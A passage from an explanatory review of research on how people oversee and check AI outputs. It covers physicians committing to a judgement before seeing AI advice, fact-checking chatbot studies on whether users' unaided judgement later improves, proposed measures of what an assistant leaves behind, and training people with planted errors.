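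Showing an overseer less is not always better. *AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment in which people who saw part of an AI's solution relied less on its wrong answers than people who saw no explanation, and people who saw the complete solution relied on them even less. A complete solution gives a checker more places to find a fault. The same review cites five studies, with 731 people in all, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out. A checker may need to see the same step that a good hint leaves out so that a learner can find it herself.

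### Committing first, and the AI as second reader

An AI can give a doctor a second opinion, as colleagues have long done, by showing its judgement only after she has recorded her own. This form of cognitive forcing fits most easily into professional work. It should protect her from being drawn to the AI's answer, but she may then be too reluctant to change her mind.

In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial*, Goh, Bunning and colleagues (2025) found little sign that physicians clung to their first answers. Fifty American physicians watched an actor describe chest pain and answered four multiple-choice questions about what to do. After each answer, they either saw advice from GPT-4 or could question it, and could then change their answer. Their accuracy rose by about 18 percentage points, from 47% to 65% for those who saw a white male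 patient and from 63% to 80% for those who saw a Black female patient. However, the experiment used only one case and the advice was sound, so it could not show whether physicians would change their answers just as readily after bad advice.

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) tests more directly whether the order of events matters. The study randomly assigned 70 American physicians to see an AI's analysis of a written case either before or after giving their own. Those who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. Those who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, and chance could explain the three-point difference in final scores. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the part that would affect a patient most, the physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored about nine points higher.

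One reason may be that the physicians' answers influenced the AI's. The physicians who went first pasted their answers into the chat along with the case. Although the AI was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of these cases. When the AI went first, its list overlapped completely with what physicians typically wrote in only 3% of cases. An AI that repeats the physician's answers adds little as a second opinion. The software could avoid this by producing its analysis from the case alone and hiding it until the physician has answered.

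Answering first also did not prevent physicians from being misled. The AI's analysis improved their score on diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Since the AI alone scored close to 90%, following it was usually wise, so these figures offer little evidence about what would happen with a less accurate AI. Answering first took somewhat longer, at 688 seconds a case instead of 631, or 723 when Everett and colleagues excluded physicians who had not followed the procedure.

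The largest of these studies involved 231 emergency physicians in Turkey. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, Cırıl, Yıldız and Akarca (2026) asked them whether each of 20 chest X-rays showed a collapsed lung, then showed them the same image with an AI system's markings and asked whether they would order a CT scan. Physicians missed a subtle case 339 times, and in 62% of those instances they said they would order a scan after seeing the marking. In the other 38% they did not, even though the marking was correct, which may be the clearest sign in this research of people sticking to a first answer. It is still not very clear evidence, because the second question was about scans rather than the diagnosis, and 30% of all responses were logically inconsistent.

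Because the AI was right about every X-ray, this study tested whether software can catch physicians' errors, while oversight requires physicians to catch the software's errors. Having physicians read the X-ray first should still help with that. If the software misses a collapsed lung that the physician has already recorded, the omission can do harm only if it leads her to withdraw her finding. If she sees the software's reading first, the omission may keep her from looking for a collapsed lung at all.

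Whether professionals would accept such rules is uncertain. Nearly all the physicians in Everett and colleagues' study enjoyed the session, including 98% of those who had to answer first, but people who volunteer for a study of AI tend to like AI. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* (Communications of the ACM), the psychologist Giuseppe Riva suggests that doctors and lawyers may accept friction where the stakes are high, while people doing routine work usually abandon systems that demand effort. Much professional checking is both routine and high-stakes, so either reaction is possible.

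### Fewer errors today and skill next year

All these experiments measured what people did while the AI, the obstacle or the evidence was present. None removed the interface and tested the same people months later, so any lasting effect on their skill is unknown.

The little evidence available does not suggest that forcing improves learning. In Gajos and Mamykina's food experiments, answering before seeing an AI recommendation produced no extra learning. Forcing may also become less effective over time. A 30-second wait gives people time to think on the first day, but by the hundredth they may use it to check their messages.

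Having the AI read second is more promising because the professional still does the whole task. If a radiologist records her findings before the software shows its own, she reads as many scans unaided as she did before the hospital bought it. She decides where to look and gets prompt feedback when the software disagrees, so this should maintain her skill better than a list of hints or a finished report.

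That depends on her reading the images as carefully as she used to. If she knows that software will check every image after her, she may enter a quick first impression and let it find the rest. A hospital that kept her recorded answers could detect this by comparing her unaided hit rate from one year to the next, and the only extra work would be the few seconds she spends typing.

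## Experiments that test later checking directly

Very few experiments have people practise checking claims with an AI and later judge whether new claims are right without it. Three that do tested members of the public on news or health claims. None showed that using the AI had improved people's later judgement. Two of them tried making people weigh the evidence for themselves, but this did not help.

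### A month with a persuasive chatbot

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 adults in the US and UK judge whether news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or AI-made fakes. The study had three sessions over four weeks. Participants judged four items alone, discussed each with a chatbot running GPT-4o, and could then change their answers. Finally, they judged new items alone.

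This chatbot looked up the headline, examined the picture and argued for its conclusion, withholding nothing. The researchers had already dropped the six items it misjudged, so it was very reliable on the rest. When people started with the wrong answer, they changed it in 81% of conversations, and their accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points.

None of that gain carried over to new items. By week four, people's accuracy straight after talking to the chatbot was 15.3 points lower than in the first session. Almost all of the fall came from people mistaking fakes for real items, while their accuracy on real items hardly changed. This looks more like a loss of skill than growing trust, because people who had only become more trusting should also have accepted more of the real items. But the whole study used only 49 items, and each person judged only a few new ones per session, so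 a few harder fakes in the last session could also explain part of the fall.

The judgements people made at the start of each session are a better measure of lasting skill, because people had not used the chatbot for two weeks. Accuracy was 6.8 points lower at the start of the last session than at the start of the first, but the 95% interval runs from 15.3 points lower to 1.7 points higher. Rani and colleagues think people were partly tired, or briefly dependent on the chatbot, at the end of a session and then recovered. The study also had no group without AI, and people who judged the same items on their own for a month might have got worse too, perhaps from boredom.

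One finding seems to favour assistants that ask questions, but it may not show that the questions helped. The researchers had a language model label the tactics in each conversation, and compared them with how well people spotted fakes. People whose chatbot asked more guiding questions tended to do slightly worse during the conversation and better alone afterwards (a correlation of 0.29). This fits research on desirable difficulties. But guiding questions were even more strongly correlated (0.46) with people's accuracy before the conversations, so the chatbot may have asked more questions of people who were already good at spotting fakes. The researchers also looked at 21 tactics, enough for a few correlations to appear by chance.

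### Two measures of what an assistant leaves behind

Rani and colleagues' 15-point fall is hard to interpret without knowing what would have happened otherwise. Trattner proposes two measures that make the comparison explicit. The first, the Epistemic Transfer Effect, is the difference that one kind of practice makes to later judgement, compared with another:

ETE(c, k) = E[Y(c) − Y(k)]

Here Y(c) is 1 if a person who practised in way c later judges a new claim correctly without AI, and 0 if not. Y(k) is the result the same person would have had after doing comparison activity k instead. E is the average over people and claims. Nobody can do both activities first, so researchers estimate the average by assigning people at random and comparing the groups.

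The second measure, Tool-Removal Cost, is how much having the assistant at hand improves judgement just after practice:

TRC(c) = E[Y(c, with the assistant) − Y(c, without it)]

The name "Tool-Removal Cost" is misleading, as Trattner acknowledges. If a calculator helps someone with long division, taking it away will lower their score even if they are as good at division as ever. A large Tool-Removal Cost therefore shows that the assistant is useful but doesn't show that its users have lost a skill.

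Trattner gives an invented example in which people later judge 70% of new claims correctly after practising with an AI, 70% after practising without one, and 60% after no practice. Having the AI at hand adds 20 points. The Epistemic Transfer Effect is then 0 compared with practising alone and +10 compared with not practising. The company that sells the AI could truthfully say that it teaches people to check claims, even though they would have learned just as much by practising without it. The relevant comparison for an employer is with what staff would otherwise do, so the effect is 0 if they would go on checking cases by hand.

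A finding of no difference also needs a precise estimate. A study that finds no significant difference may be too small to detect one, so Trattner asks researchers to decide in advance what range of differences would be negligible, and to claim equivalence only if the whole margin of error falls within that range.

### Evidence before the verdict

The closest test of whether withholding answers improves later checking is a study of health claims that Trattner summarises in the same paper. It randomly assigned 552 American adults to three kinds of practice, each with ten claims. One group saw the AI's verdict and explanation before judging each claim. A second group saw the evidence and had to judge each claim before the AI revealed the same verdict and explanation. A third practised with sources and no AI. After a median of eight days, 474 people returned to judge sixteen new claims, using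 cards that showed the evidence but no answer from the AI.

People who had judged the evidence first did no better than people who had seen the verdict first. Their odds of judging a new claim correctly were 0.791 times as high (95% interval 0.624 to 1.002, p = 0.052). If the verdict-first group got 70% right, for example, the evidence-first group would get about 65%, with a plausible range from 59% to 70%. The study therefore almost rules out a benefit from this kind of withholding. It is much weaker evidence of harm, because the difference just misses the usual threshold for significance. The researchers also could not establish that the two kinds of practice were equally good, because the results did not rule out a difference of more than five points.

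This result is disappointing because research on learning seemed to favour the design. The evidence-first group made an attempt and then saw the correct answer with an explanation, a sequence that has worked well in memory experiments. The test should also have suited them under the principle of transfer-appropriate processing, since it too asked people to judge claims from evidence.

The other group may have learned just as much by reading a correct verdict and its explanation, the way beginners learn from worked examples. Or people in the evidence-first group may have guessed because they knew the answer was coming. Trattner points out that making someone enter a judgement does not prove that they read the evidence. Ten claims may also be too few to teach anyone much. Answering first taught people nothing extra in Gajos and Mamykina's food experiments either.

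Just after the practice, the study also tested people on eight more claims, the first four with the AI and the last four without it:

| Practice | Correct with the AI | Correct without it |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 88.6% | 69.2% |
| Evidence first | 92.1% | 64.3% |

Trattner declines to call the drop of 19 or 28 points a Tool-Removal Cost, though it looks like one. Everyone had the AI for the first four claims and lost it for the last four, so tiredness could account for some of the drop. To separate the effect of tiredness from that of losing the AI, researchers would have to choose at random which claims came with help.

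The AI in the study was also always right, so nobody practised catching its mistakes. The follow-up gave participants the evidence, which an overseer often has to find. Trattner's summary omits the follow-up results for the group that practised with sources, and the separate manuscript with the full account does not appear to be public yet. The study had no group without practice, so it cannot show whether anyone's judgement improved.

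### Guided checking and searching alone

A larger experiment did include people who had no practice. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested an AI fact-checking assistant of the same name on 961 American adults. People judged whether the evidence supported rumours and news claims, refuted them, or was insufficient. One group saw Althea's verdict with a summary of the evidence. Another had guided practice, in which they chose what to examine, such as the source or earlier fact-checks, and Althea asked for their view after each step. A third group read unrelated news. The researchers later recruited a fourth group, who investigated the claims however they liked, without Althea. About ten days after their first session, the participants who returned judged five new claims without any tool.

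| Practice | Correct in the first session | Correct on new claims later | Share who returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Althea's verdict and summary | 84.0% | 60.8% | 71% |
| Guided practice with Althea | 83.5% | 58.7% | 75% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% | 67% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% | 46% |

The researchers assigned people to the first three groups at random, so those are the groups to compare. Both versions of Althea helped a great deal in the first session. Later, the people who had used it did no better on new claims than people who had read unrelated news. The reported test implies a margin of error of about eight points either way for the guided group, so a modest benefit or harm remains possible. Even on claims that Althea had helped them judge, both Althea groups fell from about 85% to 58%.

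However, the guided version is a weak test of withholding. It reveals much of the answer in the sample conversation, although Churina and colleagues describe it as giving no verdict. The claim being checked was that the language-learning company Duolingo had apologised for calling J.K. Rowling "mean" in a German lesson. After the participant commented on the source, Althea gave its own interim decision that there was not yet enough evidence. When the participant asked about fact-checks, it reported that the website Snopes had rated the claim true, which left the participant little to work out.

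To examine the claims, people in the guided group used an average of four of the five kinds of check that the researchers counted, compared with about three in the group that saw Althea's verdict. But people who used more kinds of check were no more accurate ten days later. An employer who monitored how many buttons staff pressed in a learning mode could therefore misjudge their skill.

People who had searched for themselves had the highest score in the table, 77%. Churina and colleagues suggest that only doing the work unaided taught people to check. That would fit the generation effect, but the score may have other causes. The researchers recruited this group separately, and fewer than half of its members came back. If those who returned were unusually good at the task, the comparison is unfair. When the researchers adjusted for this by removing some of the group's best scores, its average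 fell to between 63% and 67%, no longer reliably higher than the other groups' scores.

These people also showed no sign of improving. Those who returned scored 76% in the first session, when they could search, and 77% in the second. A single short session, with no feedback on which judgements were right, seems unlikely to have put them 16 points ahead of people who had read the news. Some may have searched again out of habit during the follow-up, although they were supposed to judge the claims without any tool. The instructions for the first session also allowed any website or tool they would normally use, which for some may have included a chatbot.

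### Feeling able to check

People's own impressions are a poor substitute for these tests. In Rani and colleagues' study, 18 of the 67 participants at first doubted that the chatbot was teaching them anything but came to believe that it was. One said in the last session that it had taught them to compare several credible sources. Yet on average, the participants did not get better at judging new items.

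In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) studied the gap between confidence and competence. They surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. Each survey included four mathematics problems, and people who used ChatGPT for a problem said whether they thought its solution was correct and whether they could prove it. On the hardest problem, 48% of answers were correct, while the share of people who believed their solution was correct was 35 percentage points higher. The share who thought they could prove it was 14 points lower than the share who believed it, so some people apparently trusted answers they did not feel able to check.

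This does not show that using AI made anyone worse at checking. The study had no comparison group, and different people took part in different waves. With so few participants, one person can move a percentage by four or five points. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and they asked people whether they could verify a solution but did not test whether they could. They suggest that future studies give people deliberately wrong AI solutions to see whether they find the errors.

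### What people have to practise

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, October 2026) suggests that making people judge first may not improve their checking because what matters is whether they examine the evidence, and hiding the answer does not ensure that they do. It uses the example of a claim that a sports drink improves the performance of adults who rarely exercise, when the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. People could learn just the answer, that the drink works, or they could learn a rule, to ask whether a study tested the kind of people the claim is about. The rule will also help them with claims about medicines or reading apps.

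Trattner defines a check as an attempt to apply the relevant rule to the evidence before reading an explanation. The attempt counts even if it fails, whereas copying a correct answer does not. Suppose an assistant says that the evidence about the drink is insufficient and asks the user for a verdict. The user can copy the assistant's answer without reading anything. Now suppose the assistant gives the same verdict but asks which of these changes to the trial would alter it:

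- testing adults who rarely exercise
- testing younger athletes
- running the trial for ten weeks instead of eight
- measuring performance by cycling instead of running

To see that the first option is correct, the user has to notice that the trial tested the wrong people, because the verdict does not show which option is correct. An assistant can therefore show its answer and still make someone check it, if it then asks a question that cannot be answered from the verdict alone. For example, a coding assistant could say that a refund report is correct and then ask which of four changes to the data would make the totals wrong.

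When a user is free to copy, the theory predicts that they will check more if they doubt the assistant. Their estimate of its reliability combines what they have heard with what they have seen:

estimated reliability = (w × stated reliability + correct verdicts seen) ÷ (w + all verdicts seen)

The weight w is the number of verdicts that people treat the initial statement as worth. If they are told that an assistant is right 80% of the time and give this the weight of ten verdicts, then after seeing twenty correct verdicts they will estimate its reliability at 28/30, or 93%. A warning that an assistant makes mistakes therefore has less effect on their estimate as they see more correct verdicts.

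This leads to what Trattner calls the accuracy paradox, in which an assistant that is always right may teach people less than one that sometimes errs, because they stop checking it. Trattner simulated practice with 24 claims over three weekly sessions and a test 90 days later. The figures below are typical results across a thousand sets of assumptions.

| Simulated practice | Claims people checked | Later accuracy compared with the first row |
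|---|---|---|
| Assistant always right, answer easy to copy | 16% | – |
| Same, but people hear that it sometimes errs | 40% | +2.4 points |
| Assistant that does sometimes err, answer easy to copy | 57% | +3.6 points |
| Assistant always right, question that requires a check | 100% | +5.8 points |

The simulation shows what the theory implies, not how people behave. The order of the rows follows from the theory's assumptions, especially that an explanation teaches much less to someone who has not made a check first. If people learn nearly as much by reading explanations alone, the gains almost disappear. The health-claim study gives some reason to suspect that they do, since its verdict-first group did at least as well as the group that had to judge first. However, the study does not test the theory directly, because its explanations came from the AI itself. The theory assumes a correct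 explanation that comes from an independent source and names the rule that decides the claim.

The assumption about explanations is hard to meet in workplaces. A trainer can supply a correct explanation after every exercise, but a lawyer who approves a contract may not learn for years, if ever, whether a clause was faulty. The theory also assumes that people recognise which rule applies to a new claim, which Trattner accepts is a separate problem. Recognising the rule may be the harder problem for overseers, who have to work out for themselves where to look. The theory does not cover skills that people already have, or what happens to those skills when people use an assistant every day and its errors go unnoticed. It is mainly about never-skilling, so it offers little guidance on how an experienced radiologist should practise.

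### Practice at finding errors

If people get better at checking by doing it, the obvious alternative to withholding answers is to have them look for faults in finished work. Shen and Tamkin's study gives some indirect support, since programmers without AI ran into more of their own errors and had their biggest advantage over those with AI in debugging.

Trattner cites a 2008 experiment by Bahner and colleagues in which people who had experienced an automated aid's failures checked its advice more than people who had only heard that it could fail. This is a reason to expose staff to some planted errors in training rather than just warn them that the AI can make mistakes. But the finding is about willingness to check, and someone who checks every output can still fail to recognize a mistake.

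Whether errors also teach people to recognise mistakes seems to depend on explanation. Trattner argues that novices may gain little from an assistant's errors unless somebody explains them, drawing on a 2025 review by Dieterich and colleagues of research on erroneous examples (worked solutions that contain a mistake). A trainee who searches a faulty contract and finds nothing learns little about how to find the fault. If her supervisor then shows her the missing clause and explains why it matters, she can check for it in the next contract. Beginners may therefore need to see some errors pointed out before they search for any alone, much as they benefit from worked examples before they solve problems.

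Teaching the rules of checking directly has had the most durable results. Trattner cites trials in which school lessons and a podcast taught people to assess claims about medical treatments, and they were still better at it a year later. That is far longer than the eight or ten days in the AI experiments. Churina and colleagues cite research in which people became more accurate after being taught to check a website as professional fact-checkers do, by seeing what other sources say about it. In the studies Trattner reviews, the effects of teaching people in advance to recognise common misinformation tricks faded sooner, within weeks or months.

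These results come mostly from pupils and members of the public learning to judge other people's claims, not from professionals supervising an AI. The lessons and the podcast also included more than planted errors, so they do not show that the effects of error-finding exercises alone would last as long. None of the three experiments with AI assistants included a group that practised finding errors, and none of the evidence here compares such practice with using an assistant that withholds answers.

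Training on errors could also teach people that it is safest to object to everything, if every exercise contains a fault. In Trattner's simulation, a moderate shift towards caution, with no gain in skill, raised accuracy by 4.3 points on claims that people should reject or leave undecided, but lowered it by 9.8 points on claims they should accept. On a test made up only of faulty work, that shift would look like progress. The exercises and the final test therefore both need plenty of sound work, and the trainer has to count how often people reject it.
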